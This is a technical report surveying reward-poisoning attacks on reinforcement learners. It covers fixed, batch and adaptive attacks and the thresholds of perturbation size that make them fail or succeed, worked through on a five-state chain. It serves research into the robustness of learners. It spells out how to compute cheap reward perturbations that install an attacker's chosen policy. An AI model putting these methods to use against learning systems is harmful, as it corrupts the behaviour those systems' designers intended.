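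At the medium level, the false reward for shutting the valve is higher than the one for opening it, but the learner still opens it. This is because shutting the valve leads to the full level 60% of the time, and the attack has given the full level a very low value.

The same mechanism lets an attacker who can alter rewards only at the full level install this policy, whatever the true rewards are. With the rewards in the table, he needs to change only one, lowering the reward for opening the valve at the full level from 5 to −113. The learner then shuts the valve there and loses 30 at every step from then on. The same false reward also reverses its decision at the low level, where it now opens the valve because shutting it risks filling the reservoir. A change of 118 is very large compared with the true rewards. The attacker could reduce the largest change to about 44 by also raising the reward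 for shutting the valve at the full level from −30 to −9.

### Poisoning a stored data set

Huang and Zhu's attacker alters rewards on their way to the learner. In *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019) consider an attacker who tampers with a data set before the victim learns from it. Each record contains a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The attacker knows how the victim learns, can read every record and can change any reward by any amount.

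The victim is a certainty-equivalence learner, which builds a model of the environment from the data and then acts as if the model were correct. For each state-action pair, it averages the recorded rewards and uses the observed frequencies of next states as transition probabilities, so it needs at least one record of every pair. It then solves the Bellman equation for this model.

This is not a temporal-difference method, but a temporal-difference learner that replays the same records over and over ends up with the same values. Sutton and Barto explain why in their chapter on temporal-difference learning. With a small enough step size, TD(0) on a fixed batch of data stops moving when the corrections to each state's estimate add up to zero. At that point

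V(s) = the average recorded reward from s + γ × the average of V(s′)

where both averages run over the records that start in s. This is the Bellman equation of the estimated environment, for the policy that produced the data. The same argument works for Q-learning, with the maximum over next actions in place of V(s′). An attack designed for the certainty-equivalence learner therefore also works on a Q-learner that replays the poisoned records until its table settles.

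Ma and colleagues' attacker solves the following problem:

- Minimise the size of the change to the recorded rewards.
- R(s, a) is the average altered reward for state s and action a.
- Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × the expected Q-value of the target action in the next state.
- In every state, the Q-value of the target action exceeds that of every other action by at least ε.

The third line would normally contain a maximum over actions, which would make the problem much harder. Because the fourth line guarantees that the target action has the highest value, the attacker can use that action's value in place of the maximum, and all the constraints are linear. The margin ε ensures that a smallest reward change exists. If the target action merely had to be strictly better than the others, the attacker could always make the change slightly smaller.

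The attack is possible for every target policy and in every environment of this kind. The attacker can replace the true rewards with (1 − γ)ε for each target action and −γε for every other action. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, these rewards are 0.1 and −0.9. Every state then has a value of exactly 1, and every non-target action has a value of 0. This is rarely the smallest reward change that works, but it shows that an attacker who controls all the rewards never needs to alter states or actions.

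Ma and colleagues also prove that there is always a minimum-cost attack that shifts the reward by the same amount in every record of the same state and action, which makes it a fixed attack. The victim only uses the average reward, so uneven shifts gain nothing. If the attacker's cost is the sum of the sizes of his changes, uneven shifts don't raise the cost either, so he can concentrate the whole change on a few records. Such a sparse attack may be easier to carry out and harder to detect.

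They bound the cost of the cheapest attack from both sides, for discounted reward. Let G be the largest amount by which the target action falls short of the best alternative in any state, according to the clean data, plus ε. If the attacker counts only the largest perturbation, the cost lies between

½ (1 − γ) G and ½ (1 + γ) G

The lower bound again comes from the robust region. The upper bound comes from raising the Q-value of each target action by G/2, lowering all the others by G/2, and solving the Bellman equation for the rewards that produce these Q-values. Other measures of the perturbation's size also depend on the amount of data. With T records, the total perturbation grows at most in proportion to T, and its Euclidean size at most in proportion to √T.

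For the five-state chain, with one record per state and action and a margin close to zero, the lower and upper bounds on the smallest sufficient reward change are 0.0069 and 0.132. The true minimum, 0.103, is much closer to the upper bound. An attacker can compute both bounds from the clean data before attacking, but they give only a rough idea of how large the change must be.

### How small are these attacks in practice?

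Ma and colleagues ran four experiments, all measuring cost by the Euclidean size of the change to the recorded rewards. In the simplest, an agent in one of two states earns 1 for staying and 0 for moving to the other. The attacker wants it to keep moving, with a margin of 1. The cheapest attack swaps the rewards, at a cost of 2. (The bounds for this case are 0.1 and 3.8.)

They compared this with reward shaping, in which a designer alters rewards to speed up learning without changing the best policy. With shaped rewards of 0 for staying and −1 for moving, the learner reached its final values in a single iteration and still preferred to stay. Altering every reward in a table can therefore leave the best policy unchanged.

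Two experiments used grid worlds in which the attacker wanted the agent to take a different route or go to a different goal. The third simulated a vehicle with a linear controller, and the attacker made the vehicle stop one unit away from its proper destination.

| Experiment | Size of the attack | Size of the original rewards | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different route | 2.64 | 21.61 | 12% |
| Different goal | 0.38 | 11.09 | 3.4% |
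| Vehicle | 0.73 | 112.94 | 0.6% |

In the route experiment, the attack raised rewards along the new route and lowered them along the old one, with larger changes near the start. The largest change, 2.139, was at the goal, where the agent stays and collects the altered reward at every later step.

The low ratios are weak evidence that the attacks were small, because the size of the original rewards is a poor yardstick. Adding 100 to every reward in an endless task would make the ratio tiny but leave the best policy and the cost of the attack unchanged. The action gaps are a better guide to the cost. In the experiment with two goals, the detour to the more valuable one was presumably only slightly worse than the shorter trip, which would explain the low cost.

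The attacker has fewer policies to choose from when the victim can learn only certain kinds of reward. In the vehicle example, the victim fits a quadratic loss to the data and derives a linear policy from it. The attacker can install only policies that are optimal for some quadratic loss, so Ma and colleagues have the attacker choose such a loss first and derive the target policy from it.

### Leaving the target actions' rewards alone

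When the victim learns from live experience, the attacks that change a reward table least usually have the same drawback as the 0.15 bonus, because the attacker must keep altering the rewards for as long as the learner follows the chosen policy.

*Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, the conference paper that Rakhsha and colleagues later extended, removes this drawback with one extra constraint: rewards for target actions have to stay true. The attacker makes the other actions worse instead. Because the values of the target policy no longer depend on what he does, he can deal with each unwanted action separately, and he doesn't need a solver. He lowers the reward for action a in state s by

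χ(s, a) = Q†(s, a) − V†(s) + a margin

or leaves it alone if this number is negative. V†(s) is the true value of following the target policy from s, and Q†(s, a) is the true value of taking action a once and following the target policy afterwards. This is the cheapest attack under the constraint for all the distances the paper allows, since any smaller deduction would fail.

Rakhsha and colleagues want the target policy to beat every other policy by at least ε in overall score, so the margin is ε divided by the share of time the learner would spend in s if it always took action a there. A wrong action in a rarely visited state hardly affects the score, so the attacker has to punish it more heavily.

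In the first state of the chain, the deduction has to be just over 1.385, the true value the learner loses by pushing forever, which is ten times the action gap.

Using χ instead of the action gap also gives the defender a better guarantee. The extended paper proves a lower bound on the largest perturbation in any successful attack, which for deterministic environments and false rewards alone comes to ½ (1 − γ) times the largest χ without its margin. In the chain this is 0.069, ten times the radius of the robust region and two-thirds of the true minimum of 0.103. (The theorem assumes that every policy keeps visiting every state, which is not so in the chain, but the argument for the lower bound doesn't need that assumption.)

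All the theorems in the conference paper concern average reward per step, without discounting. The extended paper covers discounted reward as well, so its results also apply to Q-learning.

### Why a good learner is cheap to attack

An attacker who leaves the target actions' rewards alone changes rewards only when the learner departs from the target policy, which a no-regret learner does less and less often. The conference paper uses this to derive a bound for average reward.

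Regret here is the learner's shortfall against the best policy as measured in false rewards, since those are the only rewards it receives. Under the false rewards, the target policy is the best one, and every departure from it loses at least ε / μ, where μ is the largest of the time shares used to set the margins. If the learner's total regret is small, it cannot have departed often:

expected departures ≤ (μ / ε) × (expected regret + 2 × the largest value of any state)

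The values in the last term are relative to the average reward, and the term does not grow with time. The attacker's total cost is at most the number of departures from the chosen policy times the largest deduction. The average cost per step is this total divided by the length of training, and it goes to zero if regret grows more slowly than time.

Rakhsha and colleagues use the example of UCRL, a no-regret algorithm that plans for the most favourable environment consistent with its data so far. Its regret grows roughly as the square root of time, so if training lasts four times as long, the bound on the attacker's total cost roughly doubles and the bound on the average cost per step roughly halves. The attacker has to know the environment, but not which algorithm the victim uses, as long as it has a guarantee of this kind. Later work studied attackers who must learn the environment as they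 go.

A guarantee of low regret is normally a reason to trust an algorithm, but here the attacker relies on it, because the victim achieves low regret on the manipulated rewards rather than the true ones.

The conference paper tests the attack on its own four-state chain, where moves to the left or right succeed 90% of the time and otherwise send the learner to a random state. The attacker wants the learner to move right in every state. Over 20 runs against UCRL, the attacker's average cost kept falling when he left the target actions' rewards unchanged. When he used the attack that changes the reward table least, his total cost grew in proportion to time. The ranking reversed when the victim planned from a poisoned reward table instead of learning, and the attack that could also alter the target actions' rewards could then have a much smaller maximum perturbation.

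For discounted reward, the extended paper replaces regret with the number of steps on which the learner takes an action that no nearly optimal policy would take. The attacker's average cost vanishes if this number grows more slowly than time. Q-learning with a constant rate of exploration doesn't meet this condition, because the learner never stops taking random actions. Rakhsha and colleagues ran a Q-learner with γ = 0.99 and a random action on one step in a thousand, and the attacker's average cost fell at first and then levelled off. The attacker in these runs could also alter where the learner's actions led, so the costs are not those of false rewards alone. A learner that keeps exploring thus imposes a small continuing cost on its attacker, but it has to take some random actions to do so.

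### Raising one reward or lowering the other

The bonus of 0.15 and the penalty of 1.5 in the wall example were both slightly larger than necessary. At γ = 0.9, the attacker needs to raise the reward for pushing by just over 0.1385, or lower the reward for moving right from state 1 by just over 1.385. The penalty must be ten times the bonus because a learner that follows the chosen policy collects the bonus at every step, for a discounted sum of ten times the bonus, while the penalty must have the same effect in a single step.

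The running cost depends on how often the learner deviates by moving right in state 1. The table gives the attacker's expected cost for each step the learner spends in that state.

| Share of steps on which the learner deviates | Raising the reward for pushing | Lowering the reward for moving right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.069 | 0.693 |
| 20% | 0.111 | 0.277 |
| 9.1% | 0.126 | 0.126 |
| 5% | 0.132 | 0.069 |
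| 1% | 0.137 | 0.014 |
| 0% | 0.139 | 0 |

When the learner deviates on 5% of steps, lowering rewards changes the total reward it receives during training by about half as much as raising them does, even though lowering changes the reward table ten times as much. The two attacks change the total equally when the learner deviates on one step in eleven. Early in training, the learner still heads for the goal most of the time and rarely receives the bonus, so raising changes the total less. An attacker who expects a short training run might therefore prefer to raise rewards.

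Combining the two attacks doesn't help at any fixed rate of deviation. Each 0.01 of bonus replaces 0.1 of deduction, so the running cost changes linearly as the attacker shifts from one to the other, and it is lowest when he uses only one. Lowering rewards also leaves more room for error, because the attacker can make the deduction as large as he likes without affecting the other states, while the bonus must stay below 0.171.

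## 2020: attacks that respond to the learner's current values

Fixed attacks are slow on the five-state chain because the false rewards at the wall cannot affect the learner until it gets there, and it has an incentive to walk the other way. Zhang and colleagues worked out what an attacker gains by watching the Q-table and choosing each perturbation based on its current values.

Their attacker can change each reward by up to Δ and is penalized for every step on which the Q-table doesn't match the target policy. They call an attack feasible if the expected number of such steps is finite even when training never ends, which means the Q-table must eventually match the target policy permanently. The target policy only has to cover the states the attacker cares about, called target states. In the chain, these are the four states other than the goal.

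### The ceiling on values still holds

When the attacker reacts to the learner, the rewards no longer come from a fixed table, so the usual convergence theorem doesn't apply and the Q-table may never settle. Zhang and colleagues prove that, as with fixed attacks, every entry stays within Δ / (1 − γ) of its true Q-value in the long run.

The proof compares the victim with two imaginary learners. Both start with the victim's Q-table, take the same actions as the victim and reach the same states. One always receives the true reward plus Δ, and the other always receives the true reward minus Δ.

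Suppose that, before some update, every entry in the first imaginary learner's table is at least as high as the victim's. This learner receives at least as much reward as the victim, and its estimate for the next state is at least as high, so its updated entry is at least as high too. By induction, its table never falls below the victim's. By the same argument, the other imaginary learner's table never rises above the victim's.

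Both hypothetical learners receive rewards from fixed tables, so they converge, and by the bound for fixed attacks their final Q-values are within Δ / (1 − γ) of the true ones. The victim's Q-values end up between those of the two learners.

### Two thresholds below which attacks fail

Under the ceiling, an attacker can raise one Q-value and lower another by at most Δ / (1 − γ) each, so he cannot close a gap between them larger than 2Δ / (1 − γ). Zhang and colleagues derive two guarantees from this limit, each using a different gap.

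- Δ₁ = (1 − γ)/2 × the smallest gap, over all states, between the best action and the second best. If Δ is below Δ₁, the learner eventually adopts the policy that is best under the true rewards.
- Δ₂ = (1 − γ)/2 × the largest gap, over all states, between the best action and the best one the attacker would accept. If Δ is below Δ₂, the attacker cannot keep the target policy in place, though he may still stop the learner from settling on the best policy.

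The smallest gap in the chain is 0.1385, at the left end, which is also the only state where the attacker wants an action other than the best one. Both thresholds are therefore 0.05 × 0.1385 = 0.0069.

The second threshold equals the radius of Huang and Zhu's robust region. They had proved their guarantee only for fixed attacks, but it now also covers an attacker who sees the whole Q-table and adjusts the attack at every step.

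Zhang and colleagues suggest that designers could protect a learner by choosing rewards that leave large gaps between good and bad actions. Multiplying every reward by ten would multiply every gap and both thresholds by ten, but this helps only if the attacker's Δ does not grow with the rewards.

### A threshold above which a fixed attack works

The third threshold is

Δ₃ = (1 + γ)/2 × the largest amount, over the target states, by which the best unwanted action beats the best wanted one

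If Δ is above Δ₃, Zhang and colleagues can write down a fixed attack that succeeds. They use the method behind Ma and colleagues' upper bound, which is to choose the Q-table first and then work out the rewards that would produce it.

1. In every target state, raise the true Q-value of each wanted action by Δ / (1 + γ) and lower that of each unwanted action by the same amount.
2. Solve the Bellman equation for the rewards that produce this new table. Ma and colleagues had proved that only one reward table does.
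3. Use the difference between these rewards and the true ones as the perturbation.

The first step moves two competing Q-values by 2Δ / (1 + γ) relative to each other, which exceeds every gap as long as Δ is above Δ₃. The attack also stays within its limit. A reward depends on one Q-value and on γ times another, and neither Q-value changes by more than Δ / (1 + γ), so the reward changes by at most (1 + γ) × Δ / (1 + γ) = Δ.

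For the chain, Δ₃ is 0.132, the same as that upper bound. With Δ = 0.2, the first step shifts each Q-value by 0.105, and the attack looks like this:

| State | Perturbation for moving left | Perturbation for moving right | New Q-value of left | New Q-value of right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | +0.135 | −0.200 | 0.352 | 0.280 |
| 2 | −0.075 | +0.011 | 0.141 | 0.644 |
| 3 | −0.200 | +0.011 | 0.280 | 0.815 |
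| 4 (beside the goal) | −0.200 | +0.105 | 0.434 | 1.005 |

Pushing against the wall now beats moving right by 0.072. Most of the other changes are unnecessary, since the learner already preferred to move right in states 2 to 4, and the construction needs a larger Δ than the true minimum of 0.103. However, Zhang and colleagues point out that the attack with the smallest perturbation stays the same even when the attacker has a larger Δ available. Their own attack grows with Δ and leaves a wider margin, so they expect it to work faster in most cases.

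Δ₃ is 19 times Δ₂ here, and the ratio depends only on γ when every state is a target state.

### Waiting for the learner to reach the wall

A fixed attack above Δ₃ eventually succeeds, but the proven upper bound on how long it takes is very large. Zhang and colleagues show that the number of off-target steps is at most a multiple of L⁵, where L is the number of steps the learner may need to try every action in every state. L can grow exponentially with the number of states if the learner usually takes the action with the highest estimated value.

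The chain shows that the attack is actually slow, which an upper bound like this can't show. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, every episode starts in state 4, beside the goal. A learner whose values already favor moving right, and which takes a random action on one step in ten, moves left on one step in twenty. It has to make three left moves more or less in a row to reach the wall, which has a probability of about 1 in 8,000.

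The recursion for the expected wait gives 8,040 steps for the five-state chain. For chains of three, four and six states it gives 20, 420 and 152,840, so in longer chains each extra state makes the wait about 19 times as long. Until the learner reaches the wall, both of its Q-values there are still at their starting value of zero, so the attacker has achieved nothing in that state. This wait probably accounts for most of the 9,430 off-target steps in the simulation with Δ = 0.2.

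The attack itself contributes to the delay. Under the target policy, the learner moves right everywhere except at the wall, so the false rewards, like the true ones, steer it away from the only state where it still has to learn the target action.

### The fast adaptive attack

An adaptive attacker can first teach the learner to walk to the wall and later to walk away from it. Zhang and colleagues' fast adaptive attack does this in three parts.

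In the basic one-step attack, if the learner has just taken an action the attacker wants, the attacker adds enough reward to give that action the highest Q-value after the update. If the learner has taken an unwanted action, the attacker subtracts enough reward to put that action's Q-value below that of a wanted one. The learner applies only a fraction α of each correction, so the change in reward must equal the required change in the Q-value divided by α.

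In the simulations, α is 0.9 and the Q-table starts at zero. Suppose the learner moves right from state 4 to the goal, but the attacker wants it to go left. The true reward of 0.9 would raise the Q-value of moving right to 0.81, while the Q-value of moving left is zero. To push the Q-value of moving right just below zero, the attacker subtracts slightly more than 0.81 / 0.9 = 0.9 from the reward. The learner will then prefer to go left the next time it visits state 4.

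In the second part, navigation, the attacker picks one target state and temporarily aims to make the learner take the shortest route there. Once the learner arrives, he teaches it the action he really wants in that state. He then picks the next target state and plans a new route that never requires a different action in a state he has already finished.

The third part is the order of the target states, in which the attacker begins with the one farthest from the start. On the chain, he first teaches the learner to move left in states 4, 3 and 2, and to push in state 1. When a new episode puts the learner back in state 4, he lets it walk as far as state 2 and teaches it to turn right there. He then teaches it to turn right in state 3, and finally in state 4. If he had finished state 2 first, the learner would turn back there every time and could reach the wall only through a random action.

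### What the speed depends on

If Δ is large enough that the attacker never has to trim a perturbation, the expected number of off-target steps is at most

k × S × A × H / (1 − ε) + A / (1 − ε) × (A / ε)ᵏ × T

Here k is the number of target states, S the number of states, A the number of actions, H the maximum length of an episode and ε the probability of a random action. T is the largest expected number of steps between any two states for a learner that takes the shortest route but still acts at random with probability ε.

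The first term covers the episodes in which the learner still has something to learn about the route, and the second covers the journeys. In a finished state, the learner's preferred action may lead the wrong way for a later journey. The learner then gets past that state only by taking a random action, so each finished state can multiply the travel time by A / ε.

In a grid world, T grows no faster than the square of the number of states. The whole bound is polynomial if H grows at most linearly with the number of states and k grows only logarithmically. The speed of the adaptive attack depends mainly on two assumptions, a large Δ and few target states.

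The chain violates the second one, because all its states except the goal are target states. With k = 4, two actions and ε = 0.1, the factor (A / ε)ᵏ is 160,000 and the bound exceeds a million steps, but the attack took 30.4. The bound holds for any order of the target states, so it doesn't account for the benefit of choosing a good one. On the chain, the farthest-first order means that the learner never has to pass through a finished state to reach the next target.

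There is no general formula for how large Δ must be. For the chain, Zhang and colleagues found by simulation that Δ = 1 is enough, which fits the perturbation of slightly more than 0.9 needed to cancel the reward at the goal. The required Δ also depends on the step size α. If the learner had already settled on its true Q-values before the attack, reversing the gap of 0.361 in state 4 in a single visit would take a perturbation of 0.361 / α, which is 0.40 at α = 0.9 and 3.61 at α = 0.1. This learner uses α = 0.9, which makes it unusually easy to steer because each visit replaces nine tenths of the old estimate.

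Some environments make even an attacker with unlimited perturbations slow. Zhang, Bharti and colleagues (2020), in *The Sample Complexity of Teaching-by-Reinforcement on Q-Learning*, consider a teacher who sees the Q-table, controls only the rewards, and leads the learner to one state at a time. In the worst case the number of steps grows in proportion to

(1 / (p (1 − ε)))ᵈ

where d is the number of moves to the farthest state, ε is now the probability that the learner departs from its favourite action, and p is the smallest probability of any possible move. This happens when a single wrong move leaves the learner in a dead end until the episode is over. If the farthest state is 20 moves away and ε is 0.1, the factor is about 8 when every move succeeds. When each move succeeds only half the time, it is about 8.6 million. The earlier bound has the same difficulty hidden in T.

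In this worst case, a learner that never acts at random is the easiest to steer, so exploration slows an adaptive attacker as well as increasing the reward manipulation a fixed attack needs over time. The same paper proves that finding the quickest attack for a given environment and learner is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

### The attacker's own learning problem

The fast adaptive attack may not be the best one, so Zhang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to search for better attacks. The attacker is the learner, and its environment consists of the victim and the victim's own environment.

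- A state of this larger problem contains the victim's state, action, next state, true reward and entire Q-table.
- An action is a perturbation between −Δ and Δ.
- After each action the victim updates its Q-table and takes its next step, which produces the next state.

Including the Q-table matters because it holds everything about the victim's past that affects its future. Without it, the same perturbation in the same situation could have different results for reasons the attacker couldn't see. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a similar construction against a victim whose policy no longer changes, so its attacker has much less to track.

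The original cost is either 0 or 1 at each step, so an attack that has almost reversed a preference scores no better than one that has done nothing. Zhang and colleagues replace it with a sum over the target states, which lets the attacker measure partial progress. Each state contributes the amount by which the value of the best unwanted action exceeds that of the best wanted one, plus a small margin, or zero if this total is negative.

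They solve the problem with TD3, a deep reinforcement-learning algorithm for actions that can take any value in a range. TD3 is itself a temporal-difference method. Training lasts 5,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each, so the attacker practises on simulated victims for up to five million steps. He can do this only because he knows the environment and the learning algorithm.

On its own, TD3 did not teach the victim all the target actions in any of four experiments, which used chains of 6 and 12 states and a 10 × 10 grid with two different target policies. It taught the target actions only in some frequently visited states. Zhang and colleagues suspect that poor exploration is the cause. TD3 explores by adding random noise to its perturbations, which is unlikely to produce the long, coordinated series of false rewards needed to bring a victim to a remote state. If the victim never reaches that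 state, TD3 collects no data on the benefit of teaching it an action there.

TD3 did work when it started from the fast adaptive attack and learned only a correction to add to each perturbation. That hand-made attack already took the victim to every target state, so TD3 could search for shortcuts.

The two target policies on the grid show when shortcuts exist. In both, the target actions form a path, so a victim that starts at the beginning visits the remaining target states by following the actions it has been taught. The hand-made attack always goes to the farthest state first. Under the first target policy, that state is the beginning of the path, and refining the attack with TD3 improved it little. Under the second, the farthest state is in the middle of the path, and the hand-made attack took about 1,000 steps, compared with about 500 for the refined attack.

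Zhang and colleagues also used TD3 to attack a DQN agent that balances a pole on a moving cart. Before the attack, the agent had learned to keep the pole up for the maximum of 200 steps. They froze every layer of its network except the last, so that the attacker had fewer numbers to track. The learned attack ruined the agent's performance much faster than a crude one that subtracted 1.1 from every reward, turning each +1 into −0.1. This is a single demonstration on a simple task, but TD3 worked here without a hand-made starting point, perhaps because the attacker only needed the agent to do badly and didn't have to teach it a particular behavior.

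### How much of the difference is due to adaptation?

On the chain at Δ = 1, TD3's refinement cut the adaptive attack's cost from 30.4 steps to 13. The fixed attack's 9,430 steps are not directly comparable because its Δ was only 0.2.

Zhang and colleagues separate the effect of adaptation from that of Δ by running attacks at Δ = 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. They include the best fixed attacks TD3 found without seeing the Q-table. These improved only slightly as Δ grew and their cost stayed high, so most of the advantage at Δ = 1 comes from adaptation. At Δ = 0.1, adaptive attacks did no better than fixed ones, because seeing the Q-table is of little use to an attacker who can't change it much in one visit.

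The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks widens as the chain gets longer. With Δ = 2 and chains of 3 to 12 states, the cost of the best fixed attack TD3 found grew roughly exponentially, while the cost of both adaptive attacks grew in proportion to the number of states, which is better than the polynomial bound guarantees. The exponential growth is weaker evidence about fixed attacks in general, because TD3 had already failed to find good adaptive attacks without help and may have missed good fixed ones too.

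A short calculation shows that no attack with Δ = 0.1 can hold the target policy on the chain forever. Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks are still feasible at this value, where all of them have costs far below 100,000 steps, and that the threshold of 0.132 is not tight. They are right that the threshold is too high, since a fixed attack works from just over 0.103, but 0.1 is below that value too.

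If one did, the learner would keep pushing against the wall and would receive at most −0.1 + 0.1 = 0 for each push, so the Q-value of pushing could not stay above 0 in the long run. Moving right would be worth 0.385 − 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) = 0.041 even if the attacker took 0.1 off all four rewards on the way to the goal. The learner would therefore eventually prefer to move right.

The attacks at Δ = 0.1 must therefore have kept the target policy in place for most of the 100,000 steps without securing it permanently. This was possible because the learner rarely returns to the wall. Once it leaves, its Q-values for state 1 don't change until it comes back, typically thousands of steps later, and until then the attacker gets credit at every step for the action ranking he left.

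The calculation applies to both adaptive and fixed attacks, and it gives the same limit of 0.103 for a larger Δ. So on this chain, watching the Q-table makes an attack several hundred times faster but does not reduce the perturbation needed for a permanent change.

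## How the discount factor decides which attacks succeed

Zhang and colleagues calculate their thresholds for the five-state chain at a single discount factor, γ = 0.9. Raising γ amplifies a perturbation that the learner receives on every step. The amplification factor is at most 1 / (1 − γ), which is 2 at γ = 0.5, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. Raising γ can also increase or decrease the true advantage of the best action, which the attacker has to overcome, so a high γ doesn't by itself make a learner easy to manipulate.

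### Changes that move values but not choices

Amplification is harmless when it affects all actions equally. If a task never ends and the attacker adds the same amount to every reward, the values shift as far as reward changes of that size can shift them, but the ranking of the actions stays the same in every state.

In a task that ends, a uniform bonus can change the learner's choices, because the learner collects more bonus by staying longer. In the chain at γ = 0.9, a small bonus c on every step raises the value of the left end by only 3.44c, since the learner finishes after four moves. In state 4, finishing is worth 0.9 + c, while wandering forever is worth (c − 0.1) / (1 − γ). Wandering is worth more once c exceeds (1 − 0.9γ) / γ, and the learner then never takes the last step to the goal. This threshold is 1.1 at γ = 0.5, 0.211 at γ = 0.9 and 0.110 at γ = 0.99.

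Some changes that differ from state to state are equally harmless. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which ones a designer can safely use for reward shaping. Their solution, potential-based shaping, gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole path, these additions cancel. The first move adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), the second adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) after discounting, and so on, until only −Φ(s₀) remains. Every action available in s₀ therefore loses the same amount, and the ranking of the actions doesn't change, however large the potentials are. (If the task ends, the final state must have a potential of zero.)

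The uniform bonus c in an endless task is potential-based shaping with a potential of −c / (1 − γ) in every state. In the chain, the same potential would require a bonus of c / (1 − γ) instead of c on the final move, and this larger bonus would remove the incentive to stay.

Ng, Harada and Russell also prove that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, shaping of this form is the only change guaranteed to preserve the best policy without further assumptions about the environment. Other changes may still preserve it in a particular environment. For example, a bonus of 0.05 for each push against the wall does not change the chain's best policy.

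The γ in the shaping formula has to be the learner's own. Suppose someone sets the potential of the chain's left end to 1.6, leaves the others at zero and calculates the perturbations with γ = 0.99:

- −0.016 for each push against the wall
- −1.6 for moving from state 1 to state 2
- +1.584 for moving from state 2 back to state 1

The same three false rewards don't change the policy of a learner with γ = 0.99, which still heads for the goal from every state, but they make a learner with γ = 0.9 adopt the attacker's target policy. For the learner with γ = 0.9, pushing against the wall forever at the left end is now worth −0.116 / 0.1 = −1.16, while moving right is worth 0.385 − 1.6 = −1.215, so it pushes. In state 2, moving right (0.539) is still better than going back to the wall (0.44).

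When the two discount factors differ, the cancellation is incomplete, and the learner in effect receives an extra reward each time it arrives in a state. This reward equals the state's potential times the difference between the two discount factors. Here that is 1.6 × 0.09 = 0.144 for every arrival at the left end. Checking whether altered rewards are harmless therefore requires knowing the learner's γ.

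Even correctly matched shaping affects learning before the values converge. The learner makes the same updates as one that receives the true rewards but starts with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s. An attacker who only wants to delay the learner could choose potentials that are equivalent to very bad initial values.

### The chain at three discount factors

The table gives the chain's thresholds at three discount factors. The values 0.0069 and 0.132 in the γ = 0.9 column come from Zhang and colleagues. The other figures were calculated for this report from the formulas shown, where g is the action gap at the left end.

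| | Formula | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action gap, g | γ³(1 − 0.9γ) | 0.069 | 0.139 | 0.106 |
| Δ below which the attack must fail, by proof | (1 − γ)g / 2 | 0.017 | 0.0069 | 0.0005 |
| Smallest Δ that works in the long run | g / (2 − γ⁴) | 0.035 | 0.103 | 0.102 |
| Δ above which Zhang and colleagues' fixed attack works, by proof | (1 + γ)g / 2 | 0.052 | 0.132 | 0.105 |
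| Smallest penalty, if the attacker alters only the reward for moving right from state 1 | g / (1 − γ) | 0.14 | 1.39 | 10.6 |

The gap comes from comparing a learner that heads straight for the goal with one that pushes once first. Both lose 0.1 on each of the first three steps. On the fourth step, which has weight γ³, the direct learner receives 0.9 and the other loses 0.1, a difference of 1. On the fifth, which has weight γ⁴, the learner that pushed receives its 0.9. The direct learner's total is therefore higher by γ³ − 0.9γ⁴.

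This gap is largest at γ = 5/6, where it is 0.145. At low γ, a difference four steps away has little effect on the learner. As γ approaches 1, the delay stops mattering and only the wasted move contributes, so the gap approaches 0.1.

The second and fourth rows apply the thresholds Zhang and colleagues proved for any environment. The third row is specific to the chain. The attacker does best by adding Δ to every push and subtracting Δ from each of the four moves to the right. Pushing forever is then worth (Δ − 0.1) / (1 − γ), and the route to the goal loses Δ(1 + γ + γ² + γ³), which equals Δ(1 − γ⁴) / (1 − γ). With V for the true value of the left end, pushing wins if

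(Δ − 0.1) / (1 − γ) > V − Δ(1 − γ⁴) / (1 − γ)

Multiplying by 1 − γ and collecting the terms in Δ gives Δ(2 − γ⁴) > 0.1 + (1 − γ)V. The right-hand side is the action gap, since one push loses 0.1 in reward and delays the future rewards, worth V, by one step.

In the last row, the attacker doesn't change the reward for pushing, so pushing forever is worth −0.1 / (1 − γ). To make moving right worth less than that, he has to reduce its value, V, by more than V + 0.1 / (1 − γ), which equals g / (1 − γ).

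### When a patient learner really is easier to attack

As γ approaches 1, the guaranteed-safe perturbation in the chain shrinks to zero, but the perturbation the attacker needs approaches 0.1. The attacker needs about twice the guaranteed-safe amount at γ = 0.5, 15 times as much at 0.9 and 192 times as much at 0.99. The guarantee is therefore almost useless for judging how hard this attack is against a learner with a high γ.

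The limit is 0.1 because pushing loses 0.1 on every step, while reaching the goal ends the losses. Unless the attacker makes pushing at least break even, finishing will always have the higher value for a learner whose discount factor is close enough to 1.

Other environments lack this protection. Suppose a learner chooses once between two rooms and stays in the chosen one forever. Both rooms give the same reward on every step, but entering the first gives 1 extra. The action gap is 1 at every γ. An attacker who wants the learner to choose the second room adds Δ to every reward that follows from that choice, including the reward for entering, and subtracts Δ from every reward that follows from choosing the first. This changes the difference between the two choices' values by 2Δ / (1 − γ), so the attacker needs Δ to be just over (1 − γ) / 2, which is exactly where the guarantee ends. This threshold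 is 0.25 at γ = 0.5, 0.05 at 0.9 and 0.005 at 0.99.

The two cases differ in how much reward the learner loses in the long run by following the target policy. In the room example, it loses a reward of 1 only once, and a learner with γ close to 1 will give that up for a tiny false reward it can collect forever. If the target policy instead earns d less than the best policy on every step, the attacker's Δ must be at least about d / 2, even when γ is close to 1. In the chain, the minimum is the full d, because the attacker can't lower the rewards of a learner that has already finished.

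### Small bonuses and large penalties

The smallest sufficient bonus for pushing equals the action gap g, so the smallest sufficient penalty is 1 / (1 − γ) times as large. That is twice the bonus at γ = 0.5 and a hundred times the bonus at γ = 0.99. A higher discount factor therefore favours attackers who can add a small bonus repeatedly over those who can penalise only a single departure.

A higher discount factor γ narrows the range of bonuses that install the target policy without also drawing the learner back from state 2. The range is 0.069 to 0.275 at γ = 0.5, 0.139 to 0.171 at γ = 0.9, and 0.1058 to 0.1079 at γ = 0.99. An attacker who slightly misjudges the values of a learner with a high γ is likely to miss this range and either change nothing or draw the learner to the wall from every state.

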